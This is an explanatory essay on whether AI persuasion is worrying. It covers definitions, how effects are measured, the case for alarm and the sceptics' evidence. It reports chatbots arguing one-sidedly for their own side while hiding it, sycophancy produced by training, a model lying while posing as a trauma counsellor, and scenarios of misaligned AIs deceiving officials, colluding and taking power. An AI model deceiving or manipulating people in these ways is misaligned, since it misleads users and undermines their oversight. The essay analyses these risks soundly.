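# Should AI persuasion worry us? Exaggerated fears and the ethical, epistemic and political reasons for concern

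## What persuasion is and how its effect is measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change people's beliefs, feelings or behavior by communicating with them. Most of the current debate is about chatbots that run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and can argue for almost any position. Researchers, philosophers and AI companies disagree about whether this ability should worry us, and why.

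The question has become practical. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). About half of American adults use chatbots, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Election campaigns have started sending voters AI-written text messages, sometimes to win them over, as CBS News describes in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Hackenburg and colleagues' main finding is that AI now changes minds more effectively than expert human persuaders in text conversation.

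People who know these facts draw opposite conclusions from them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would be superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and in October 2026 Elon Musk expected "many people", perhaps including himself, to succumb to super-persuasive machines. Tadepalli (2026) quotes both in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and then argues that the striking results from studies have not carried over to the outside world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that the ability is real but doubts that it will make as much difference as some claim. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, is even reassured. These writers disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use the word "persuasion" for several different things.

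### Informing, persuading, manipulating, coercing

A receptionist who tells a caller which days the clinic gives flu vaccines, and has no stake in what the caller does next, is informing. A nurse who wants the caller to come in, and explains how much the vaccine lowers the risk of a hospital stay, is persuading. If the nurse falsely says that only two doses remain to make the caller hurry, that is manipulation. An employer who threatens to sack anyone who stays unvaccinated is coercing.

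Persuasion means intentionally changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour through communication, without force or threat. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from coercion on the grounds that the other person can, at least in theory, resist it. Manipulation works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or otherwise bypassing their reasoning, though philosophers dispute the exact definition.

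Writers differ on whether manipulation is a kind of persuasion or its opposite. El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" as an umbrella term for both honest argument and manipulation, as does *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on the subject. According to *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people*, bioethicists mostly reserve the word for influence by reason and argument, and call everything between that and coercion manipulation. Simon makes the same distinction between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which influences them without doing so.

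The wider usage suits experiments better. As Jones and Bergen point out, a person or chatbot told to change someone's mind is likely to mix sound reasons with tricks, and a one-sided selection of true facts falls somewhere between the two. But on the wider usage, a figure for how persuasive a chatbot is doesn't show how it persuaded people, so manipulation needs its own name wherever the difference matters.

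### Rational persuasion and two kinds of harm

At the honest end of the range is rational persuasion. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, give four conditions for it, which in plain words are these:

1. The persuader brings it about that someone adopts an attitude.
2. The persuader does so only by giving that person reasons for the attitude.
3. The person adopts the attitude because they recognise at least some of those reasons.
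4. The persuader intends all of this.

The second condition excludes hypnosis, as well as threats and bribes, which give someone an incentive to hold a view but offer nothing in support of it. The third excludes cases where a speaker changes someone's mind by accident rather than by argument. Suppose a caller lectures a friend about the poor security of the friend's old phone, and the friend ignores the lecture but decides to buy a new phone because the line sounds bad. The fourth condition distinguishes the act of persuading from speech that merely happens to have that effect. Anything that meets all four conditions counts as rational persuasion, but Mitchell and Douglas leave open whether other things might count too.

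Mitchell and Douglas use "reason" to mean a fact that actually counts in favour of the attitude, so a falsehood is never a reason, however convincing it sounds. On a strict reading, a chatbot that backs nine sound arguments with one invented statistic fails the second condition, even if the listener reasoned faultlessly.

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google, apply a similar distinction to the output of AI systems. Output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways that probably damage people's ability to decide for themselves. They admit that the two are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness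 coach may cite solid research on exercise and shame a client about their body in the same session.

This division leads to a second one, between process harms and outcome harms. A process harm lies in the way someone is influenced, while an outcome harm follows from what the person then believes or does. Manipulation involves a process harm whatever happens afterwards, because it damages the person's autonomy. Outcome harms can occur with or without manipulation. In one of El-Sayed and colleagues' examples, an AI system gives someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and the person develops an eating disorder. Outcome harms also depend heavily on circumstances. Advice to count calories helps one user but endangers another who is already underweight, so a general rule against it is hard to write.

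On this scheme, rational persuasion has no process harms, provided the audience can understand the reasons. But Mitchell and Douglas argue that even rational persuasion can be a pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong in one respect, though other considerations may outweigh it.

### Can a machine persuade?

If persuasion is intentional, it is unclear whether AI can persuade anyone. McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, illustrates the role of intention with a follower who is extremely deferential to a political commentator on politics. The follower comes to believe that higher taxes would harm the economy as soon as they learn that the commentator thinks so. The commentator has influenced the follower but has not persuaded them. Many people hold that AI systems have no intentions or other mental states. If they are right, a chatbot can influence people as the commentator does but can never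 persuade them.

One could respond by dropping intention from the definition of persuasion, or by trying to show that AI systems have intentions. McKenna instead follows the philosopher Luciano Floridi in treating AI as a persuasive technology, comparable to radio or television. People who broadcast by radio have intentions even though the radio itself has none. The persuader is then whoever uses the chatbot to change minds, and the four conditions apply to that person or company. However, a company may not know which arguments its chatbot gives, or even which attitude the chatbot is arguing for. McKenna suggests that it may be enough for the company to intend that people adopt some attitude on the basis of some reasons the chatbot supplies.

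This works well for a campaign that uses a chatbot to persuade undecided voters, but it doesn't cover unintended influence, for which there is also evidence. Burtell and Woodside warned in *Artificial Influence* (2023) that systems may persuade in practice even if nobody designed them to. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots' ordinary summaries of historical events shifted readers' social and political opinions. Dolan reports in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026) that this can happen even when the questions are neutral and the answers factually accurate.

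A language model's advice can favour the side the model itself picks. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) made six models pick a side on 220 contested questions, then, in fresh conversations, presented them with a user who leaned one way and wanted help thinking the question through. The replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when the user leaned against the model's side, compared with 16% when they leaned the same way. Of the replies that argued against the user, 85% never mentioned that the model had a side. The models differed widely in how much their own side affected their advice, and Pradhan and colleagues attribute the differences to training, "deliberately or not". The study scored only the replies, so it doesn't show how many real users would have changed their minds.

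If some would, but no one at the company wanted that result, then on McKenna's account no one has persuaded these users. Manipulation does not fit easily either, because the definition that El-Sayed and colleagues quote also requires intention. Some writers use the word anyway. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots that offer several viewpoints, describes political bias and flattery in chatbots as means of manipulating users. This looser usage is understandable, since users are in much the same position whether or not anyone planned the bias. It is less clear who should be held responsible. A company can plead ignorance if it has never measured its model's leanings, but if it has measured them and releases the model unchanged, it can hardly call the effect an accident, even though it did not set out to persuade anybody.

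Definitions that look only at a system's output, like El-Sayed and colleagues' own, do cover these cases. But without some stand-in for intention, as Jones and Bergen point out about deception, it is hard to tell a random error from a falsehood that a system produces because someone instructed or rewarded it to. They suggest looking at the mechanism, by asking whether the behaviour comes from imitating examples in the training text, from direct reward during later training, or from instructions in the conversation itself.

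### How researchers measure a change of mind

Researchers don't need to settle any of this to measure persuasion's effect, because an experiment can record how much people's views change without identifying whose intention changed them. The difficulty is knowing what people would have thought without the conversation. Researchers therefore randomly assign some people to talk to the persuasive chatbot and others not to, so that on average the groups are alike in every other respect.

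The first experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues used the usual design. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, in the control group, a chatbot that talked about a neutral subject. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards everyone rated the proposal again. The study needs a control group because people's answers can change for reasons other than argument, such as answering a second time or having just spent a quarter of an hour chatting. The effect of persuasion is the difference between the final ratings of the persuasion and control groups, statistically adjusted for each person's initial rating.

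Researchers report such differences in points on the scale or in standard deviations. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely answers spread around their average, and dividing by it allows comparison between studies that used different scales:

effect in SDs = (average of persuaded group − average of control group) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose 2,000 people rate a plan for free bus travel from 0 to 100. Half then discuss the plan with a persuasive chatbot, and their average rises from 50 to 57. The other half, the control group, chat about gardening, and their average rises from 50 to 51. The chatbot's effect is 6 points, because the control group's ratings rose by 1 point without it. If the standard deviation (SD) is 25 points, the effect is 6 ÷ 25 = 0.24 SD. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move someone from the middle of the control group to above about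 59% of it. If opinions were closer together, with a standard deviation of only 12 points, the same 6-point effect would be 0.5 SD. The standardized effect would be about twice as large, even though the chatbot changed ratings by the same number of points.

"Percentage points" need even more care, because the phrase has at least three meanings in this research. Hackenburg and colleagues use it for points on the 0–100 attitude scale, where a 10-point average shift does not mean that 10% of people changed sides. Simon compares a shift of that size to a drinker who walks into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaves lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment on charitable giving, a percentage point is one penny of a £1 bonus. The third meaning is a share of people, as in Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion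 has little effect on political views*. They measured the effect of one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, and reported it three ways:

- 0.36 standard deviations;
- 0.49 points on a five-point scale;
- 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, treated as a yes-or-no vote.

All three figures describe the same conversations, and a newspaper would probably print the third. It looks so large partly because a yes-or-no count treats even a small shift, from neutral to mildly in favour, as a full change from no to yes.

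The setting of a study matters as much as the unit. Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers recruit people, assign them to a conversation and question them about their views. These measure the effect of a persuasive conversation once it takes place. A field experiment randomises people under ordinary or nearly ordinary conditions of use, so its result also depends on whether the conversation happens. An effect measured in one setting is therefore a poor guide to the effect in the other. Velez and colleagues ran both kinds of experiment in one project. They compared overt persuasion, in which the conversation is openly devoted to changing a view, with stealth persuasion, in which a chatbot inserts arguments into conversations about other things.

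### Five views

There are five views on how worrying AI persuasion is. The most alarmed is that AI will become so much more persuasive than any human that it overpowers people's judgement, which Floridi calls "hypersuasion". Sceptics think this fear is exaggerated, because attention is scarce and people are harder to persuade than the alarmed suppose. Some moral philosophers hold that persuasion can wrong a person even when it consists only of good reasons. The epistemic worry is that people who take their arguments from machines will have weaker grounds for their beliefs and understand them less well. The political worry is that a few companies could come to control what McKenna calls the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments available to a society when it discusses an issue. A person can hold more than one of these views. McKenna, for example, thinks Floridi's position is alarmist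 but is still worried, mainly about who controls the supply of arguments.

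## The view that AI will out-persuade people and that this is dangerous

Human persuaders get tired, cost money and can talk to only so many people, most of whom they hardly know. These limits have always given the public some protection. The most alarmed view is that AI removes these limits while also becoming better at persuasion. People who hold this view disagree about which change matters more, and so about what evidence would prove them right.

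### Floridi on hypersuasion

According to Floridi (2024) in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, AI differs from earlier persuasive technologies in its personalisation, efficiency and predictive power. A television advertisement makes the same appeal to everyone watching, while an AI system can predict what will work on one particular viewer, produce it for almost nothing and try something else tomorrow. Floridi's longer article on the subject, also from 2024, adds that this influence is relentless and can nearly always reach people, because they now spend so much of their lives partly online. Hypersuasion is the resulting power to limit and shape people's capacity for free and independent decisions, steering their thoughts, emotions and actions in directions that the underlying algorithms have set in advance.

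AI can do all this without winning arguments. Floridi's example of such AI is the recommender system, the software that chooses which videos, posts or products someone sees, and it can influence people without asserting anything. Its selection of news can confirm what people already believe and leave opposing groups less able to talk to each other. Its suggestions can also shape people's preferences in films, schools, jobs and politics. Campaigns can use AI to withhold information selectively, aim messages at narrow groups of voters and fake recordings. Floridi fears that all this will break up the shared public debate that democracy depends on.

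Floridi's longer article calls the technology "double-charged", because it is in tension between good and evil uses, and allows that losing some autonomy may benefit the person persuaded, their society or the environment. An example might be an app that wears down a smoker's resistance until the smoker quits. Floridi proposes protecting privacy, keeping competition between persuaders fair, making clear who is accountable, and educating and involving the public, all backed by laws and regulators. These remedies fit the diagnosis fairly well, because a system with less personal data has less to tailor its messages with, and where several persuaders compete, none has a person's attention to itself.

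The diagnosis needs more evidence. Floridi's overview gives no estimate of how much AI changes votes or deepens divisions, and it partly repeats an older fear about social media that may have been wrong. Even *Risks from AI persuasion*, a GPT-3-era essay that raises many of the same concerns, says that social media probably does not increase polarisation.

### Trusted assistants and correlated beliefs

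That essay starts from the sceptical premise that a stranger should not be able to change someone's important decisions in a short conversation, because our ancestors gained from resisting manipulation as well as from manipulating others. The author finds some support for this in politics, where canvassing seems to have small effects and only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. But people are much more open to friends and partners, who have months or years to influence them. A company that makes chatbots could perhaps supply every voter with a close friend, which no campaign can do.

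In *Risks from AI persuasion* the way round human caution is therefore a relationship, and for an AI assistant it goes like this:

1. The assistant gives someone correct and useful answers about daily life, where they can check them.
2. They start to ask its advice on questions where they can't check the answers, and expect it to know more than their friends do.
3. They let it filter what they read, for example by summarising the news for them, and find it hard to switch to another product.

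This person does not have to be gullible, since careful people also trust a source that has usually been right. The trust only has to last until the next conversation, so the assistant does not have to change anyone's mind permanently.

The author thought developers might build such systems without meaning to. A company that trains its assistant on customer ratings will tend to get one that tells people what they want to hear. Training such systems deliberately also looked affordable. At $20 an hour, $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations with paid testers, who could report their opinions afterwards. The author admitted that these reports are a poor guide to lasting influence, because what people say right after a chat may differ from what they believe or do a week later.

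The essay gives a 30% chance that such an assistant will become possible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning. It gives the same odds for a companion bot with as much influence on someone's opinions as a charismatic, opinionated partner. It gives 15% for something much stronger, an AI that about half of people would come to trust above other sources even after a warning that it might lie to them. The author calls these "very made-up numbers" and guesses that the whole threat is about a tenth as large as the more standard worry that AI systems will pursue goals their makers never intended.

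The author's deeper concern was how beliefs spread. At present, ideologies lose followers and children adopt their parents' beliefs imperfectly, which leaves room for other ideas. AI tutors and companions could prevent both. The most aggressively promoted ideologies would then spread, and whether they were true would matter less. Parents who feared manipulation by other people's AI would have more reason to keep their children away from it. At the extreme, the author imagined stable authoritarian rule, or closed communities that could no longer cooperate with each other.

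In *Artificial Influence* (2023), Burtell and Woodside gave reasons why a machine might be good at persuasion. It can draft many replies and send the one most likely to work, much as a politician might choose between speeches by several speechwriters. It never runs out of patience, and it can use its conversations with other patients to adjust its approach to one. They also listed disadvantages. A chatbot has no body language and no first-hand experience, so it can review a restaurant but has never tasted food, and many people distrust new technology.

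Their warning about human control depends on people's beliefs becoming correlated. If machines hold most of society's persuasive power, people's beliefs may come to follow the machines' output closely and therefore resemble each other. This can make group decisions less reliable. Suppose 101 councillors vote on a flood barrier, and each follows a different adviser who is right 70% of the time, independently of the rest. The majority will then be right more than 99.9% of the time, because most of the advisers will rarely be wrong at once. If all 101 follow the same adviser, who is also right 70% of the time, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, because there are no independent votes to outweigh that adviser's mistakes.

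Whoever runs the shared adviser also gains influence over every vote. Burtell and Woodside suggest that people's beliefs might come to depend on the few who run the systems, or drift towards whatever views are profitable, such as those that make consumers more predictable. The market would offer limited protection. Companies have a commercial reason to avoid obvious falsehoods, which make a product look unreliable, but less reason to avoid plausible ones that users are unlikely to catch. People could lose control in this way gradually, without anyone planning it.

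*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a post from early 2026, applies the argument about trusted assistants to people in government. Its author thinks the usual picture of a persuader as a salesman with a pitch is misleading, because officials would have excellent reasons to believe a highly competent AI adviser. Those who distrusted it would work more slowly than rivals who trusted it. The danger is that the AI could make a rare false claim among many true ones, and might need only selective emphasis to make it convincing. However, the post assumes that the AI is already trying to deceive, that different systems may collude and that nobody has taken precautions. It therefore shows how much harm persuasion could do if developers had failed to control their systems, but not how likely that failure is.

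### The current case from Forethought

The fullest recent case for alarm comes from Forethought, a research organisation, in two articles published in October and December 2026. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, argues in five steps:

1. AI's ability to manipulate and influence people is well within the human range today.
2. It could go well beyond the best humans, and is reasonably likely to do so soon.
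3. Superhuman manipulation would be a key ability in many of the likeliest early ways for AI to take power from people.
4. Even without that, persuasion at or above the level of the best humans could be catastrophic. It could mislead people while they are deciding how to handle superhuman AI, or fix preferences that they would not have reached by better reflection.
5. People should therefore do much more to prevent and counteract it.

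The fourth step doesn't depend on hostile machines. *Risks from AI persuasion* gives the example of whether AI systems can feel anything. A society could wrongly decide that they can, perhaps because millions of people had grown attached to companions that claimed to suffer, or that they can't, perhaps because companies didn't want obligations to their products. If persuasive AI then made the prevailing view very hard to revise, the mistake might last.

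Linch uses "superhuman" to mean clearly better than the best humans in several important respects, and asks readers to imagine an AI better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. Such an AI could be superhuman overall and still be mediocre at comedy, for example. The case does not require hypnosis or irresistible arguments.

"Persuasion" has an equally wide meaning here. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes it as a family of abilities for shifting people's beliefs, preferences, emotions, attention or identity to get them to do what one wants. These include deceiving people, building relationships, inventing ideologies and changing what people expect others to do. For example, a general who becomes convinced that all the other generals support a coup may join it, which helps make the belief true. The December article adds flattery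 that training has produced without anyone intending it. The main exclusions are crude threats and plain bribes. Much of this is what this report calls manipulation, and some of it happens without anyone intending to persuade.

This broad definition changes how present systems rank. Linch places mid-2026 AI somewhere between professional persuaders and the best humans at changing an attitude in one text conversation, but between the median person and the median professional when persuasion includes the whole family of abilities, exercised in the world. Linch can therefore be cited accurately both for the claim that AI already out-persuades professionals and for the claim that it does not yet match a typical one.

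The main reason for the lower ranking is that AI persuasion seems to have had little effect outside experiments. Linch also observes that industries built on persuasion have adopted language models at about the normal rate for office work, far more slowly than software engineers have. This is reasonable evidence, but it doesn't separate how persuasive the systems are from how much firms use them. A firm might hold back a very persuasive system because it feared lawsuits or because its customers would not talk to a machine.

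Experiments also look too tame under the wide definition, because researchers normally forbid their chatbots to lie. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o based on an internet forum where users invite others to change their minds. In OpenAI's own test, contractors rated the model's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. When researchers from Zurich secretly used the model to post on the forum itself, it reached the 98th percentile of real users. It also lied freely, in one case posing as a trauma counsellor. This gives some reason to think that experiments that forbid lying understate what a dishonest operator could achieve. However, the gap does not show how much the lying helped, since one test scored the quality of arguments and the other whether people changed their minds.

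After new reports in November 2026 on how fast AI was speeding up AI research, Linch later thought it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion would arrive before AI research was fully automated, and leaned towards pausing AI as the greater priority. *Risks from AI persuasion* had already explained that the order matters because, once AI systems can plan strategically better than people, persuasion is only one of many tools they might use, and a society prepared only for persuasion would have focused on the wrong threat.

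### Three claims that need different proof

These arguments tend to run together three claims:

1. AI can persuade better than the best humans.
2. There is no low ceiling on how persuadable people are.
3. More persuasive power means more harm.

Someone can accept any one of them and reject the others, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

To show that AI persuades better than the best humans, researchers need to test it against them with the same audience, topic and time. They have largely done this for short text conversations, in which AI has outperformed expert debaters and professional canvassers. For persuasion in Linch's wide sense, the contest would have to run for months, include relationships and negotiation, and measure what people do. An early step in that direction was Cicero, an AI that Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game with private negotiation.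 Burtell and Woodside recount that it came first in an online tournament against 21 people, who learned only afterwards that it was a machine. That is impressive, but winning an online board game doesn't show that AI can match a diplomat like Zhou Enlai.

A persuader can also win a contest while barely changing the audience's opinions. If the best human shifts opinions by 2 points on a 100-point scale and the machine shifts them by 4, the machine is twice as persuasive, but most people still think roughly what they thought before. To find out whether persuasion has a low limit, researchers would have to improve the persuader, lengthen the exposure and see whether the effect keeps growing. They would need to test convictions people care about and actions that require some sacrifice. McKenna suspects that the effect would level off, because people are on the lookout for untrustworthy sources.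 *Risks from AI persuasion* gives examples on both sides. Attempts at extreme mind control, such as the American MKUltra programme, had little success. Yet some brain injuries leave people certain of things that all the evidence contradicts, for instance that impostors have replaced their family. Inducing a specific, chosen belief seems much harder, though.

The limit on how far people can be persuaded may well be lower in ten minutes with a stranger than over years with a trusted adviser. If short conversations stopped becoming more persuasive as models improved, that would be strong evidence against the fear of irresistible arguments, but much weaker evidence against the fear of trusted assistants. To test that second fear, researchers would have to follow people for months as they used assistants they had chosen themselves, and see whether users who come to trust an assistant on questions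 they can check also trust it on questions they can't.

Persuasive power can also do good. Linch cites an experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, an effect that was still present two months later. To prove harm, one would have to show what AI persuades people of, whether rival persuaders cancel each other out, and whether people end up worse off than if politicians, advertisers and friends had influenced them instead. Harm can also grow without AI becoming more persuasive. Burtell and Woodside set their threshold at AI more persuasive than 99% of humans, which current systems have probably passed in text conversation. But the problem their councillors face would arise with a much less persuasive adviser if everybody used it, so on that point the case for alarm is stronger than its emphasis on superhuman ability suggests.

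Linch's worry about preferences becoming fixed too early is the hardest to prove. People whose values AI had settled for them would presumably report being satisfied with those values in a survey. To show harm, researchers would need some idea of what these people would have concluded after better reflection, which they can't learn from a control group. They could at least check whether people who rely on an assistant still encounter the best case against their own views and can state it.

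## The view that the fear is exaggerated

Most sceptics accept that chatbots change minds in experiments, and Simon even calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. But the sceptics doubt that this persuasiveness will matter much in a society where people are suspicious and busy and have mostly made up their minds. Their arguments draw on psychology, the record of political campaigns and research on why politics goes wrong, and any one of them could fail without the others failing.

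### Why people are hard to fool

The cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier think evolution made gullibility unlikely. People depend on what others tell them, but speakers often have interests of their own. If listeners believed everything, speakers would lie whenever it benefited them. Listeners would then do better to ignore speech, and communication would collapse. Sperber and Mercier think it has survived because listeners can tell good messages from bad ones well enough to make listening worthwhile. In 2010, Sperber and colleagues called this ability epistemic vigilance, which involves checking whether a source is competent and honest before believing it.

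In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) summarises how this checking is supposed to work. People check a message as they take it in rather than afterwards. They consider whether the speaker knows the subject, means well and has been right before. They notice hesitation and misplaced confidence, and compare the message with what they already believe. Some of these habits may be innate, but people learn many of them, as they learned to discount advertising during the twentieth century.

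In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) collect the evidence that such defences work. The largest source is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, covering more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. On average, people were good at telling false news from true, and when they erred, they more often disbelieved true news than believed false news, which is the opposite of what gullible people would do. Other experiments show that people give their own opinion more weight than someone else's even when they have no reason to think themselves better informed. Fact-checks correct false beliefs but hardly change how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote. Repetition makes claims more believable in the laboratory, but this effect also has limits. When researchers repeatedly showed people false statements by Donald Trump, Republicans believed them more and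 Democrats believed them less.

If people are this resistant, it is puzzling that so many fear mass persuasion. Simon and Altay point to the "third-person effect", the tendency to think that propaganda works on others but not on oneself. The philosopher Dan Williams asked an acquaintance who was worried about AI and elections whether AI disinformation might trick her into voting for the Conservatives, a party she hated. She smiled and conceded that it would not. But her confidence proves little, since people who underestimate their own susceptibility would give the same answer.

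The evidence on news also has a gap, because someone who can reject a false headline may still give in to a skilled persuader who selects true facts. Vigilant people can also change their minds when given good reason. Most people accepted at once that Queen Elizabeth II had died, because they trusted the journalists who reported it, and most people change their answer to a logic problem when someone demonstrates the right one. A chatbot that offers plausible arguments on demand might therefore persuade people who would ignore a slogan. Simon and Altay reply that good arguments should help true conclusions most. Experiments on conspiracy theories give this reply some support, but Simon and Altay concede that chatbots can also pick facts to defend dubious positions.

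Maynard raises a more fundamental objection, that vigilance relies on cues that are informative in people because they take effort to produce. A colleague who explains pension rules fluently has probably studied them, and one who gives up an evening to help with the forms probably means well. A chatbot is fluent whether the rule is real or invented, and its patience takes no effort. Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals" because the fluency and helpfulness are genuine but don't carry the information they would in a person.

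People have learned to ignore other signals that take little effort to produce, such as a salesman's praise for a car, because they know the praise is easy to give and can see the salesman's motive. A chatbot's answer, by contrast, looks as if it took effort, fits the question exactly and comes from something with no visible stake in the matter, although the company behind it may have one. This matters because, in Maynard's description of vigilance, people look for reasons to doubt a message and accept it when they find none. Users can also leave the checking to the chatbot by asking it whether an argument is sound or a source reliable.

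Maynard presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly, and expects the effect to weaken in several situations:

- someone has warned users that the system may mislead them;
- users know that they are making an important decision;
- they know the subject well;
- they are comparing the answer with other sources;
- they have repeatedly caught the system making mistakes.

Several of these conditions hold when a voter argues with an openly partisan chatbot in the last week of a campaign, but none hold when someone casually asks an assistant what a new tax does and doesn't check the answer. The reply therefore supports the fear of trusted assistants better than the fear of campaign bots. People may still learn new defences against trusted assistants, as they did with advertising, provided they find out when the assistant was wrong.

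*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that bears indirectly on the hypothesis. About 5,200 people were randomly assigned to a chatbot, a three-minute video of a teacher or an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher both argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The chatbot raised support for immigrants' access to such benefits by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the teacher by 0.35, and about 0.2 points of each effect remained five weeks later. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it told participants that it was human or that it was an AI. That fits Maynard's account, because knowing that they were talking to a machine did not make people more guarded. But if chatbots get past defences that stop human speakers,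 this one should have been more persuasive than the teacher, and it wasn't. Newer models do persuade people more effectively than expert human persuaders in conversation, but that might be because they make better arguments, not because people's vigilance fails.

### What campaigns achieved before AI

In 1992, the political scientist John Zaller gave a different reason why persuasive messages change few minds. A voter must first receive a message, by coming across it and understanding it, and then accept it. According to *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a summary of the theory, people who are more engaged with an issue are more likely to receive messages about it. People resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to see the conflict. The people most likely to receive a message are therefore often the best at rejecting it.

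In simplified form:

chance of changing someone's mind = chance that they receive the message × chance that they accept it once received

Suppose a party sends a message to its opponents' supporters. It reaches 90% of the political enthusiasts, but only 2% of those accept it, so the party wins over 1.8% of that group. It reaches 10% of the people who ignore politics, and 30% of those accept it, which makes 3%. It reaches half of the people who follow the news a little, and 20% of those accept it, which makes 10%. If the three groups are equally large, the party wins over about 5% of all these supporters. An experimenter who paid all of them to read the same message would win over about 17%, because everyone would receive it.

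This is the main reason for caution about the laboratory results on AI. Chen and colleagues included the first step in their estimates and put the cost of persuading one voter at $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 by ordinary campaign methods. However, a campaign could not easily expand its use of the chatbot, because that would require millions of voters who are willing to chat, whereas it can buy more television advertising whenever it has the money.

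The most thorough evidence on what campaigns achieve comes from Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. They combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new studies of door-to-door canvassing. Their pooled results from the earlier experiments were as follows, in percentage points of support for the candidate or side that the campaign favoured:

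| Contest and timing | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

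The first row means that contact in the last two months persuades about one voter in 800, or about one in 175 on the most optimistic estimate. These experiments compared voters whom a campaign had contacted with similar voters whom it had not. Opponents did not know which voters were in which group, so they could not have cancelled out the effect by targeting only the contacted ones.

In the new studies, canvassers from Working America spoke to voters on their doorsteps, so the voters certainly received the message. The canvassers were good at their job, and in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary they raised support for their candidate by about 11 points. In Ohio in late summer 2016 they raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by 0.12 standard deviations, but the effect had gone when researchers questioned the same voters again near election day.

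Kalla and Broockman think party labels explain the pattern. By the end of a general election, voters have heard the arguments they care about and can use the label to identify the candidate who suits them. Primaries and ballot measures have no such label, so a new argument can sway voters. In Zaller's theory, people answer survey questions with whatever considerations come to mind most easily. Just after a visit these include the canvasser's, which helps explain why the effects fade later.

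Political advertising also appears to have small effects. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments conducted over 29 weeks of the 2016 American presidential campaign. The experiments tested 49 current campaign advertisements on 34,000 people, some of whom saw a car insurance advertisement instead for comparison. On average, a campaign advertisement moved opinion of its target by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The effects varied little with the viewer's party, the sponsor, the tone or whether the viewer lived in a battleground state, so the small average did not conceal large effects on particular groups.

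Their design also suggests why many people believe that the right advertisement can have a large effect. Some individual weeks produced large results by chance, ranging from a shift of nearly half a point in the wrong direction to a gain of 0.43 points, according to the paper's *Errata*. If journals had published only the statistically significant weeks, readers would have seen a few large effects, most of them in the wrong direction, and might have invented theories to explain them.

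Coppock and colleagues give the best reply to the sceptical reading of their own results. They measured the effect of one more advertisement in a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands, and in a close election even small effects can decide who wins. Suppose a campaign contacts 2 million voters in a state. If it persuades one in 800 to switch sides, it gains 2,500 votes and its opponent loses 2,500, which changes the margin by 5,000. At one in 175, the margin changes by about 23,000. Only the second effect would be large enough to change the winner in a state decided by 10,000 votes.

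However, the effect of one advertisement doesn't simply multiply with the number people see. Simon and Altay cite an experiment that showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months and found very little effect. Hewitt et al. (2024) conclude that campaigns can use experiments to find out which advertisements persuade, but that mainly rich campaigns benefit, because they can afford to show those advertisements widely. AI might reduce the cost of finding persuasive advertisements without reducing the cost of showing them.

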